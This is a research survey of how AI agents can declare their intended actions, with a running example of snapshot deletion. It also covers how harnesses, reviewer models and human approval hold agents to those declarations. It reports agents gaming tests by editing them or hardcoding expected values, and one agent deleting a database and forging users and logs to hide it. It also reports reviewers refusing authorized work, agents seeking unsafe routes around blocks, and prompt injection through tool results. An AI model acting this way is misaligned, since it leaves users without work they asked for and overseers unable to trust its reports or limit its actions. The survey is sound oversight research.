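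A second model could write the limits instead, working only from the user's message. Since it reads no files or web pages, hostile text in them can't influence it, but it also knows less about the task. Zhu and Wang gave three open-weight models 55 invented requests each and compared the certificates they wrote with reference answers. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact limits on objects in only 18% to 58%. GPT-OSS-120B, which did best on the limits, also marked 86% of high-risk requests as safe to carry out immediately. Newer models may do better, since these are well behind the current frontier. Still, a fixed rule can send every deletion to review without relying on a model to judge the risk.

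A second model may be more useful as a reviewer of the agent's draft, but it may also hold back authorized work. *DelegationBench* cites a study in which models that judged proposed actions did this far more often than they let unsafe work through. For the snapshot task, a sensible division would be for the agent to draft the fallback, a second model to look for missing steps, and the user to accept or reject the end state, since the user will be left with a full disk if the agent stops.

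### How much detail helps

More detail makes a declaration easier for a program to check but harder for a person to read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read agents' permission requests carefully. The true share could well be lower, since people were judging their own habits. One participant said there was no way to go through all the requests. That participant and two others preferred to limit an agent to a particular file, folder or working directory, which is coarse but easy to understand.

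The declaration could give the harness and the user different amounts of text. The harness can compare twelve snapshot IDs with every tool call. The user needs to see how much the agent will delete, why it chose these snapshots, how long they stay recoverable, and what happens if the agent stops. Wang and colleagues limit the goal in their contracts to 100 words by default, which may keep it short enough for someone to read.

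Strict fields can also block useful work. Zhu and Wang used their trial records to calculate what would have happened if the system had required exact limits in a standard form. The share of attack or ambiguous trials that produced an unjustified draft would have fallen from 20% to zero, but the share of legitimate requests that produced a usable draft would also have fallen, from 33% to 14%. The second drop was partly due to the models often writing badly formed tool calls, so it might be smaller with a better model.

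The amount of detail a declaration needs depends on how much harm a mistake could do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends that an uncertain agent prefer reversible actions, and that irreversible actions require a stronger justification. Moving a snapshot to a recoverable area could reasonably need less detail than deleting it. A declaration may not be worth requiring for reading a list of snapshots.

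### Precise declarations of the wrong objects

Even if every field in the usable version is correct, the agent could still delete the wrong snapshots. The user asked it to delete "old snapshots", which the agent took to mean those over 90 days old, but the user may have meant those from before the last software release. Some of the twelve may be month-end copies that the finance team uses every year. These would be over 90 days old, free of legal hold and not open in any program, so none of the declared triggers would stop the agent from deleting them.

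Listing IDs shows which objects the agent has chosen, but the choice may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues note that a precise contract can describe the wrong scope, and in their tests agents changed the wrong objects only when the request had not given exact IDs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their system, which can establish that a proposed action is consistent with a recorded intent but not that the record captures what the person wanted.

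The agent can reduce this risk by declaring how it interpreted the request. Next to the quotation it could write, "I took 'old' to mean more than 90 days old, which covers these twelve of the forty snapshots." A user who had the software release in mind would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, whereas twelve ID numbers would probably mean nothing to them. If the agent sees two reasonable interpretations that lead to different snapshots, it should ask the user before it declares anything. If nobody notices the mistake before the agent acts, the finance team has 7 days to notice that its month-end copies are missing before the storage system deletes them.

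## What holds an agent to its declaration?

An agent can write down a plan and then do something else. Two studies from 2026 measured how often this happens when the plan is only text in the agent's context. In one, Oota and colleagues had agents write their own plans. In the other, *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues gave coding agents a plan that came with the agent software. Both studies tested whether agents followed a series of steps, and neither tested limits on scope or a declared fallback.

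Oota and colleagues tested three models on four sets of tasks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two collections of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified). A program matched the declared steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as kept if every step that called for an action appeared in the declared order, and it ignored extra actions in between. An agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop, wash it and put it in the coffee machine could also visit a second countertop along the way and still be counted as keeping its plan.

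Even with this leeway, the share of runs that kept the order ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software bugs to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena. Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73% of plans with up to three steps, 31% of those with six or seven, and 6% of those with more than ten.

These shares are approximate. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, they agreed on only 71%, a modest improvement on chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The program's judgments matched each person's about as well as the two people's matched each other. Many of the plans also let the agent revise later steps as it learned more, so some departures may have been sensible.

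### Does enforcing the plan help the agent succeed?

Oota and colleagues also built executors, programs that run a plan in the way the agent declared. These keep the declared order by construction. Some of them also solved many more tasks, as the results for DeepSeek-V4 show:

| How the agent worked | Household tasks solved | Software bugs fixed | WebArena tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
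| Plan in the context, not enforced | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| No plan, three attempts, a model picks one | 52.6% | 41.0% | 45.2% |
| One fixed plan, enforced | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Several plans tried, a model picks one | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

The method in the last row usually tried three or four plans, each from a fresh start, so it had more chances to succeed. Judging by the row with three unplanned attempts, extra attempts explain only a small part of DeepSeek-V4's gain on the household tasks, but all of it on software bugs, where three attempts without a plan did slightly better. The household result differs for Qwen3.6-35B, where at least one of three unplanned attempts succeeded on 75.8% of tasks, not far below the 79.6% for the method that tried several plans. An agent on a live server can't retry this way,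 because once it has deleted snapshots it can't start again with an untouched disk.

The executor that handed subgoals to separate workers made only one attempt, so retries don't explain its results, but it generally used more computation than the simpler methods.

A single fixed plan is the closest of these to a binding declaration, and enforcing one has had mixed results. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4's success rate was 10 percentage points lower with an enforced fixed plan than with a plan it was free to ignore. But on the household tasks, Gemma-4-26B's success rate rose from 15.3% to 51.5% when the executor enforced its plan. Enforcement may help a weak model follow its plan but prevent a stronger one from adapting.

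An agent that follows its plan in order may also fail to finish it. Within the allowed number of steps, DeepSeek-V4 completed its whole fixed plan on 59% of household tasks, 9% of Mind2Web tasks and 1% of software bugs. An agent bound to a sequence will therefore often stop with only some of its changes made, and it needs a fallback for that situation.

### How to score compliance

Liu and colleagues analyzed 21,120 runs of one coding agent, SWE-agent, with four models and eight versions of its plan. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They scored each run on three measures, which all have a maximum of 1:

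- Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order takes the step at which each phase first occurs, finds the largest set of phases that began in the planned order, and divides its size by the number of planned phases.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. One kind of unplanned activity would lower it to 4/5.

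The overall score is the geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3), so a high score on one measure can't fully make up for a low score on another.

In one run, the agent wrote a reproduction test at step 1, first looked through the code at step 5, first patched it at step 8 and first validated the patch at step 10. The plan was to look through the code before writing the test, so in planned order the first occurrences are 5, 1, 8 and 10. At most three of these four numbers form an increasing sequence (1, 8, 10, for example), so the order score is 3/4. All four planned phases occurred and no others did, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. The overall score is (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91, even though the agent failed to fix the bug.

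In another failed run, the agent only found the code and patched it, without testing its work. The run still scored 0.63 overall, with 1/2 for coverage, 1/2 for order and 1 for fidelity.

These measures are better suited to studying working habits than to checking safety, because they record only which kinds of activity took place. If the snapshot agent deleted a thirteenth snapshot, its score would not change, since its plan already included deletion. The measures are easy to apply consistently, though. When two of the researchers sorted 320 actions into phases by hand, their labels and the program's agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99). Agreement on whole plans was weak in the other study, which suggests that a declaration is easier to check one action at a time.

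Agents varied in how closely they followed the standard plan, and compliance was only loosely related to success. For two of the four models, runs that fixed the bug had significantly higher compliance than runs that failed. For GPT-5 mini, successful runs had lower compliance, but the difference was not significant. That model often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder set of bugs, but that comparison used only 31 bugs from the set.

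### Ways of binding an agent

The table lists five ways to hold an agent to its declaration, ordered roughly by how much choice they leave the agent. A developer can combine them.

| Method | What it can stop | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Forgetting the plan | Any departure the agent chooses to make | A longer context |
| Human approval | Plans that a person recognizes as wrong | Bad plans that the person approves without reading | Waiting and attention |
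| Reviewer model | Plans or calls that the model recognizes as wrong | Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the agent | More computation, and some refusals of legitimate work |
| Code that checks each call | Calls outside the declared scope | Harmful calls within the scope | Exact scopes and narrow tools |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool calls that hostile text tries to add | Hostile text inside the data that a planned call uses | Little room to adapt |

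### Reminders

In one of their eight settings, Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan in the agent's context every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, while the others complied about as much as before. The reminders may have helped mainly by keeping the agents on the task. Even with the reminders, GPT-5 mini covered only about three-quarters of the planned phases.

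Reminders also repeat any flaws in the plan, and a poor plan can do harm even when nothing enforces it. When Liu and colleagues left one phase out of the standard plan, agents generally did worse than with no plan. Two of the models normally wrote reproduction tests without a plan, but they did so less consistently when given a plan that omitted that phase, apparently because they took the omission as an instruction to skip the tests.

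DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drops, but they are weak evidence about planning. Without the reproduction phase, it produced malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 bugs. It did the same on 413 when the only change was a request to summarize its work at the end, so almost any change to the prompt seems to have disrupted its tool calls.

### Human approval

A person can know things that no program has on record, such as which snapshots the finance team uses every year, so human approval is the best chance of catching a plan that is precise but wrong. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that an agent pause for explicit approval before any critical or irreversible action, such as a payment or a change to a live database.

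A user's approval binds the agent to the plan only if the harness stores the exact version the user saw and compares later tool calls with it. If the harness instead runs whatever the agent requests, a user who approved the deletion of twelve snapshots has approved only a prediction of what the agent will do.

The larger problem is that reviewers come to approve plans routinely. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer receives 200 plans a month, one of them harmful, and that reading each carefully takes three minutes, or ten hours in total. A reviewer who approves them all unread is right about 199 of them and saves those ten hours. The habit seems harmless until the harmful plan arrives, and by then the reviewer has had little practice at noticing one. In the survey of software practitioners described earlier, fewer than half believed they read agents' permission requests carefully.

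Declarations can reduce the number of approvals a user has to give. The snapshot task involves at least twelve tool calls that change something, and the user could approve them all at once by approving the declaration. This works only if code checks each call against the declaration, since otherwise a single approval lets the agent do anything for the rest of the job. Reviewing a declaration is also harder than reviewing one command, because it takes longer to read and a mistake in it affects every step.

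An organization can save reviewers' attention by not requiring approval for reversible steps. The snapshot agent's moves can be reversed for seven days, so they might need no approval, while emptying the recoverable area early would always need it. The organization could also test whether reviewers read the plans by occasionally including one with a known mistake and counting how many of them approve it.

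### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer model doesn't get tired and can read every plan and tool call, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, if both models take "old" to mean more than 90 days old, the reviewer will approve the wrong snapshots. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest giving the reviewer a different prompt or using a different model to make shared mistakes less likely.

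Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested AI models as judges on records of finished runs. They gave separate judges separate questions, such as whether the plan was good, whether the agent followed it and whether each tool call was correct. Together the judges found 267 of the 281 errors that human experts had marked, while a single judge with a general prompt found at most 154. This is a good reason to split up a reviewer's job, but the judges could see how each run turned out, which is impossible for a reviewer approving a plan in advance.

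Plan quality was one of the harder things to judge. The judge for plan quality found 52% of the errors in its category with a handwritten prompt and 76% after automatic tuning of the prompt. The sample may have been small, since these figures match 11 and 16 errors out of 21. This judge was also the least consistent across repeated runs. The tests mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so current models may do better.

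Oota and colleagues give another reason not to rely on a plan's appearance. They had a model score the household plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the results. The scores barely predicted success, with correlations of at most 0.18. Most types of plan averaged above 2.4, so the scores had little room to vary, which may partly explain the weak correlations. But the plans that agents ignored most were among the highest rated, and the agents with those plans solved the fewest tasks.

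### Code that checks each tool call

Code can enforce part of a declaration without judging whether the plan is good. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a programming language whose programs can't act on the outside world directly. A program can only produce a request, stored as data, that specifies an action, its target and parameters, and some context. The software that runs the program then handles each request in a fixed sequence.

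In the snapshot task, the agent would request a move of snapshot 6 to the recoverable area. The harness would then check whether "move" is a permitted action, whether snapshot 6 is on the declared list, whether the declaration is still in force and whether another program has the snapshot open. It would log its decision before moving the snapshot or refusing the request. A request to move a thirteenth snapshot would fail because that snapshot's ID is not on the list, however good the agent's reasons are. McCann's design also allows a third decision, which is to suspend the request until someone outside the program authorizes it.

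The check is reliable because it requires only a simple test on a piece of data. If the agent's tool is "move the snapshot with this ID", the harness just looks up the ID in the list. Predicting what a whole program will do is much harder. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no general method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever touch a snapshot outside the list. So if the tool is "run this script", the harness can't always tell from the script what will happen. However, somebody has to build the narrow tools, and an agent limited to them can do less.

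McCann, who works at the company Mashin, gives machine-checked proofs that no action in this language can bypass the check. Those proofs hold only if the agent has no other route to the outside world. An agent with access to an ordinary programming language often has several, and the speedrun model found one that its developers had missed. A harness that checks tool calls therefore also needs a sandbox around any code the agent runs.

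Errors can also enter when someone turns a request into a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing what agents may do. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Code would enforce the wrong translations just as strictly as the right ones. A list of snapshot IDs needs no such translation, but it can still include the wrong snapshots.

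The review also shows that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure good results. In one study of household agents, monitoring during the run reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another study, of agents handling customer transactions, the system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings those agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they looked for other routes and some of those were unsafe too. Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating, since each rests on only one or two studies.

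If each unsafe attempt has a 6% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%. Limiting how often an agent may retry after a refusal would reduce this risk. A declared fallback might also reduce it by giving the agent a permitted alternative when the harness refuses a call, but these studies did not test that.

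### Fixing the sequence before reading anything

Plan-then-execute designs leave the agent the least choice. A planner model turns the user's request into a structured list of steps, which a person or another program may check. An executor then carries out the steps one at a time. Hostile text that arrives after the list is written can't add a tool call to it, but can still change the content that passes from one step to the next.

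How tightly a declared plan constrains an agent depends on the executor. Del Rosario and colleagues describe executors ranging from a simple program that makes the calls listed in the plan to a full agent that chooses its own actions within each step. If a full agent carries out a step such as "clean up the disk", hostile text can influence everything the agent does within that step.

One recommended safeguard is to give the executor only the tools it needs for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the executor has a calculator but no access to email during the calculation, so no text it reads then can make it send a message. Another proposed design uses two models, in which a "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text and passes on only specific facts in a strict format. The planner never sees the text itself.

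A similar filter could deal with the risk of hostile instructions in the snapshots' names. The harness could remove the names and give the planner only ID numbers, ages and sizes, which leave little room for instructions.

Del Rosario and colleagues argue that plan-then-execute can also cost less, because the large planning model may need to run only once while smaller models or ordinary code do the rest. The main drawback is that a fixed plan has no next step when something unexpected happens, such as the sixth snapshot being in use. The system could request a new plan, but if the planner first reads the error message or other outside text, that text can influence the plan. A declared fallback can avoid this problem. The planner writes the steps for restoring the snapshots at the same time as the main plan, and the executor switches to them when a trigger fires, without another model call.

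### Holding the agent to the outcome

Checks on tool calls enforce the scope but not the primary outcome. An agent could stay within its scope, move three snapshots and wrongly report that it has freed 200 GB. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness should also accept a task as complete only when the record contains specific evidence, such as test results or a comparison of files before and after. It describes a case in which a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes, and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. A check on tool calls could have blocked the deletion, and a demand for independent evidence could have exposed the false records.

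Ng and colleagues examined the documentation of 12 public agent systems and found such a requirement in only two. Other systems may have one without documenting it.

The snapshot declaration already lists the evidence the harness would need. The harness should also accept the fallback's end state as a valid finish. Otherwise, an agent that found a snapshot in use would have a reason to fake the evidence.

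### Training agents to keep to plans

Developers could also train models to follow plans. In OpenAI's report on its long-running model, discussed earlier, training the model to remember instructions on long runs kept it better behaved. This is somewhat encouraging, though remembering instructions is a broader skill than keeping to a declaration the model has written itself.

Liu and colleagues' results show why this kind of training is difficult to assess. When they removed the plan, two of the models still went through most of its phases, probably because they had learned to work that way in training. High compliance with a standard plan can therefore come from habit rather than from following the plan. Changing the order of the phases helps to distinguish the two. When the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Its order score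 on successful runs was 0.75, compared with 0.99 when it received reminders of the standard plan.

Liu and colleagues want developers to train models to follow whatever plan they are given instead of building particular workflows into them, but they did not test such training. They suggest using compliance scores as feedback on how a model works, but warn against simply maximizing them, because departing from a plan is sometimes the right decision. Their measures also would not penalize a model for deleting a thirteenth snapshot. A model rewarded instead for matching its own declaration might learn to declare very little.

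Ng and colleagues doubt that training can ever be enough. They argue that it only makes good behavior more likely and that its failures may go unnoticed, whereas developers can see when an agent breaks a formal rule and fix the problem. They acknowledge that agents can exploit formal rules too. Training could still be useful alongside a harness, since an agent that tends to keep to its declaration will face fewer refusals and make fewer attempts to get around them.

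### Following a bad plan

An agent can follow its plan exactly and still do harm, so adherence should not count as evidence of safety. Similarly, Jia and colleagues score plan quality and plan adherence separately because an agent may strictly follow a plan that doesn't solve the user's problem.

The standard plan in the coding study required agents to write a test that reproduced the bug before they changed the code. On some bugs, the agents wrote a wrong test and then repeatedly patched the code to try to satisfy it. With no plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug. In 31 cases across the four models, an agent succeeded without the plan and consistently failed with it. Liu and colleagues caution that the models may have seen some of the solutions in training, which would have made the test unnecessary.

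Stronger binding makes this problem worse. An agent free to depart from its plan might notice that one of the twelve snapshots is labeled a month-end copy and leave it alone. An executor that just runs the approved list will move it to the recoverable area with the rest. The log will show twelve planned moves and no deviations, so a reviewer who looks only for deviations will find nothing wrong.

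## Do declarations prevent or expose unwanted actions?

A declaration can prevent an unwanted action if writing it makes the agent reconsider, or if a reviewer reads it and refuses. It can also expose an action it doesn't prevent. Wang and colleagues' study of intent contracts mainly tested prevention. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) tested exposure in *EPISTEME*. In both studies, the agent declared one step at a time. Neither tested whether an agent carries out a declared fallback, so the results apply only to stated intentions.

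### Ninety-six ambiguous requests

Wang and colleagues had a strong model, gpt-6.1-terra, plan the work and a smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, check it. They compared three ways of dividing the job:

- Under blind review, the planner writes a command. The small model reads the user's messages, a record of earlier commands and the new command, and approves or refuses the whole of it.
- Under intent-visible review, the small model also reads the planner's stated goal and its quotation from the user, once code has confirmed that the quotation is genuine. It must judge the command by its effects and refuse if they don't match the goal.
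- Under contracts, as described earlier, the planner submits a goal and a quotation instead of a command, and the small model writes the tool call.

They also ran each model alone, and ran the strong model alone under the standing rule to write down its intent before each change. The rule included a warning that somebody would audit a sample of these declarations, but nothing read them during the run.

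The requests came from AmPermBench, a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Each of the 96 is a request for the agent to cancel jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. The purpose is clear, but it is often unclear which objects the agent should act on. A quarter of the requests give an exact ID. The rest refer to the user's own object for a ticket, to the user's objects across a range of tickets ("my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx", for example), or to objects in a range with no owner specified.

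A program scored each run by comparing what changed with the correct answer. A run counts as safely completed if the agent did all the authorized work and changed nothing else. A run can both include an unauthorized action and leave authorized work unfinished, so the same run can count in more than one column below.

| Arrangement | Safely completed | Unauthorized action | Incomplete | Median time |
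|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 9 | 15 | 77 | 25 s |
| Strong model, declaration nobody reads | 7 | 10 | 82 | 25 s |
| Blind review | 10 | 10 | 76 | 82 s |
| Intent-visible review | 7 | 2 | 87 | 96 s |
| Contracts | 12 | 10 | 76 | 179 s |
| Small model alone | 4 | 1 | 92 | 11 s |

Most runs ended incomplete under every arrangement. The requests referred to the target environment by terms such as "workbench lane" that appeared nowhere in it, and many agents stopped to ask what the terms meant.

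### A declaration that nobody reads

Unauthorized actions occurred in 10 runs with the rule to write down intentions and 15 without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Results differed on seven requests. On six, the agent took an unauthorized action only without the rule, and on one, only with it. If the rule had no effect, each of the seven would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, would occur in 16 of 128 cases (p = 0.125).

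The agent also often ignored the rule. A text search found the required marker in only 14 of the 30 runs that changed something. But it found the marker in 8 of the 10 runs with an unauthorized action, so a missing declaration can't explain most of the errors. (The search covered the whole output, so the marker may not have come before the harmful change.) This pattern is roughly what one would expect if the errors were honest mistakes, because an agent that misreads "my stale jobs" will declare a plan based on that misreading and then carry it out.

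### Why 2 against 10 is not a clean win

Among the arrangements that used the strong model, intent-visible review had the fewest runs with an unauthorized action, 2 compared with 10 under blind review. Nine requests led to an unauthorized action only under blind review, and one only under intent-visible review, which gives p = 0.021. This p-value overstates the evidence, partly because many of the requests are similar. All 96 come from 16 templates, and six of the nine that failed only under blind review were about restarting services. Wang and colleagues also report 24 p-values for these requests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and about one would fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

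The larger problem is that the agents changed something in only 9 runs under intent-visible review, compared with 20 under blind review. The error rate was lower, with 2 errors in 9 runs compared with 10 in 20, but 9 runs are too few to be confident in that difference. Safe completions also fell, from 10 to 7.

The reviewer that saw the intent approved 48 of 62 commands that would change something (77%), and the blind reviewer approved 55 of 74 (74%), so the first was not simply stricter about such commands. But the planner proposed them in fewer runs when the reviewer saw the intent (34, against 48 with the blind reviewer), perhaps because earlier refusals had discouraged it from acting. The two arrangements also differed in the check on quotations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the intent.

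Wang and colleagues then added a sentence to every request to explain the unfamiliar term, leaving the ambiguity about the targets as it was. The agents acted more often, and most of the advantage disappeared:

| Arrangement, clarified requests | Runs that changed something | Of these, unauthorized | Safely completed, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 35 | 14 (40%) | 21 |
| Blind review | 58 | 25 (43%) | 32 |
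| Intent-visible review | 37 | 18 (49%) | 19 |
| Contracts | 64 | 29 (45%) | 35 |

The figures for the two reviewers were now 18 and 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.143). In every arrangement, 40% to 49% of the runs in which agents changed anything included a wrong change. The strong model working unchecked took the fewest unauthorized actions, apparently because it acted least often.

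Seeing the intent still made the reviewer refuse more. There were 7 fewer unauthorized actions than under blind review, but also 13 fewer safe completions. If both differences are real, showing the reviewer the intent is better only when an unauthorized action does more than about 1.9 times (13/7) as much harm as a safely completed task does good. That may well be true of deleting data, but probably not of restarting a test service.

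### Naming the wrong objects in advance

Contracts did not reduce unauthorized actions. They tied with blind review on the original requests and had the highest count on the clarified ones. They did expose what the agent was about to do. For every object an agent changed under a contract, the contract's goal had named that object beforehand. This was true of all 56 objects on the original requests and all 181 on the clarified ones. These included the wrong objects, so someone comparing the contracts with the user's request could have found every error before it took effect.

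The planners under review named only 2 of 16 changed objects in their goals under intent-visible review, and 4 of 54 under blind review. They usually named the objects in their commands. The exceptions on the original requests were 15 objects changed by scripts that selected targets with a filter, so a reader could not have identified them from the command alone.

The perfect score follows almost directly from the design, because the small model can't look at the environment and so can act only on objects that the contract names. Wang and colleagues tried telling it to refuse unless the user's messages showed that the user wanted this change to these objects. It refused 10 contracts instead of 5, but the number of runs with an unauthorized action rose from 29 to 30. When a contract lists jobs by ID and correctly quotes "my stale jobs", the small model can't tell whether those jobs belong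 to the user, because it would have to check the environment.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the checker should be able to inspect the environment. But that isn't enough if the checker is a small, weak model that also chooses which objects to act on. In a smaller test on 30 of the original requests, the planner typically submitted one contract for the whole task, and the small model inspected the environment and chose the objects itself. It took unauthorized actions in 15 runs, compared with 3 on the same requests when the planner submitted a contract for every step. A broad declaration leaves the choice of objects to whoever carries it out, although this test also changed which model made that choice.

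### Refusing only part of a step

Contracts had a clearer advantage when a step mixed authorized and unauthorized work. Wang and colleagues tested this with the altered messages mentioned earlier, in which only the planner's copy contained an extra, harmless request. They ran each of ten small tasks three times with each method. The user's own task was completed in 27 of 30 runs under contracts and 16 of 30 under intent-visible review. The extra work was never done under either method.

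The reviewer did worse because it could only accept or refuse a whole command. After a refusal, the planner had to try again without the extra work, and in 13 runs it never did. Under contracts, the small model could leave the extra part out. Three runs still failed under contracts because every contract in them quoted words the user had not written, and code rejected them all. In a second set of tasks, with an extra item inserted into a list of four changes, 24 of 24 runs were completed with contracts and 19 of 24 with the reviewer. These are small tasks that the researchers wrote themselves, and contracts had no such clear lead over blind review on the benchmark.

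This advantage comes with slower runs. A typical run under contracts took about three minutes, seven times as long as with the strong model alone, because the planner needs a new contract each time it looks at something. Three minutes may not matter for a job that deletes data, but a similar slowdown would be hard to accept on an hour-long task.

### Tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating

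Wang and colleagues' agents made mistakes while trying to help, but studying whether declarations expose cheating requires tasks on which researchers can be sure an agent has cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by altering the tests in existing programming problems to contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests demand two different answers for the same input.

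The agent's instructions put the description first, so an honest agent fails and should report the faulty test. An agent that passes has cheated. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned whatever the test expected. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one-off tasks based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. (It dates from 2025, and current models may behave differently.)

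Bobadilla and colleagues used the short problems to test a harness, also called EPISTEME, that runs a command only if the agent attaches a type and a reason. Three of the seven types are read-only: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are setting up, making a lasting change, reverting a change and cleaning up. The reason is free text of at least 20 characters.

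The harness compares the agent's files before and after each command and writes the result next to the declaration, in a journal the agent can't edit. If a command declared as read-only changed a file, or a cleanup deleted a file the agent hadn't created, the harness records a contradiction. When the agent edits a file with a file-editing tool instead of a command, it must give a reason, but the harness assigns the type.

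Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, attempted 206 tasks each. Server errors and timeouts spoiled 12 runs, leaving 400. Fixed rules that did not depend on the agent's declarations identified 49 runs as cheating, 18 by Qwen and 31 by Mistral.

### What the journal exposed

In 44 of the 49 cheating runs (90%, 95% confidence interval 78% to 96%), the agent disclosed the cheat in its stated reason. One agent wrote that it was putting in a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values" to pass the tests. In 3 of those 44 runs, the file comparison also contradicted the declared type, because the agent had edited the test file with a command it called read-only or a revert.

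The other five runs had neither a disclosure nor a contradiction. In three, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, such as "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." In the other two, it also changed the program and gave only a general explanation.

The automatic comparison therefore did not expose any cheat that the agent had not already admitted. Only the two people who read the agents' reasons did so, and they agreed on 46 of the 49 runs before discussing them. The comparison could check few edits, since the agents made 1,989 with file-editing tools and only 98 with commands declared as lasting changes. Requiring a declared type for every edit would let the harness detect more false declarations, but it would miss the most common cheat, because an agent that tailors its program to a faulty test could truthfully declare a lasting change.

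The two readers also had an easier job than an auditor would, because they judged only the steps that carried out the cheating, in runs the rules had already flagged. An auditor without those rules would face about 7,000 tool calls in the 400 runs, each with a reason. The study doesn't measure how many cheats such an auditor would miss or how many honest runs they would suspect. For test files, the harness can provide a simpler safeguard by flagging any change to a file its operator has marked as protected, whatever the agent declares. The 44 exposed runs don't depend on those flags.

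None of this shows whether declaring a reason prevented cheating, because every agent had to declare one. Small changes in instructions can greatly affect how often agents cheat on these tasks. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and report inconsistent tests, instead of just telling it to pass the tests without modifying them, its cheating on the conflicting version of the short problems fell from 92% to 1%. An explicit option to quit also reduced cheating in some models.

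The lack of a comparison group also weakens the result on exposure. Agents often comment on what they are doing without being asked, so an ordinary transcript might have contained many of the same admissions. Running the same tasks on the same models without the two fields would help show whether declarations prevent unwanted actions and whether they expose them.

### Should a reviewer read the agent's reasons?

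Anthropic hides an agent's stated reasons from the reviewer in auto mode, even though agents admit so much in them. Auto mode is a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't "talk the classifier into making a bad call", for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, which could contain hostile instructions.

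Anthropic tried other versions of the classifier. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching agents that had gone further than the user wanted. It caught the most when it was given only the tool calls, but then it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The first test added the agent's text and the tool results together, so it doesn't show how much harm the agent's reasons did alone.

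Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to withholding this information. If the user never mentioned job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID by searching or made it up. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Showing it the agent's reasons could make this mistake more likely if they quoted something from the user that sounds like permission.

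The classifier did much worse on ambiguous requests. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on AmPermBench, it let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This was partly because it doesn't check file edits inside the project, but even among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of those it should have stopped. The test never gave the classifier the agent's reasons, so we can't tell from it whether they would have helped.

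OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing model reads the agent's visible updates to the user and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the reviewer refused the action in 90.3% of invented cases where an agent went too far. They also found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands that the user had not approved. The 90.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's figure because the two companies used different cases.

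Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned, which compared the two products on web pages and other content containing hostile instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore comes from the models, and the test provides little evidence about whether reviewers should read reasons.

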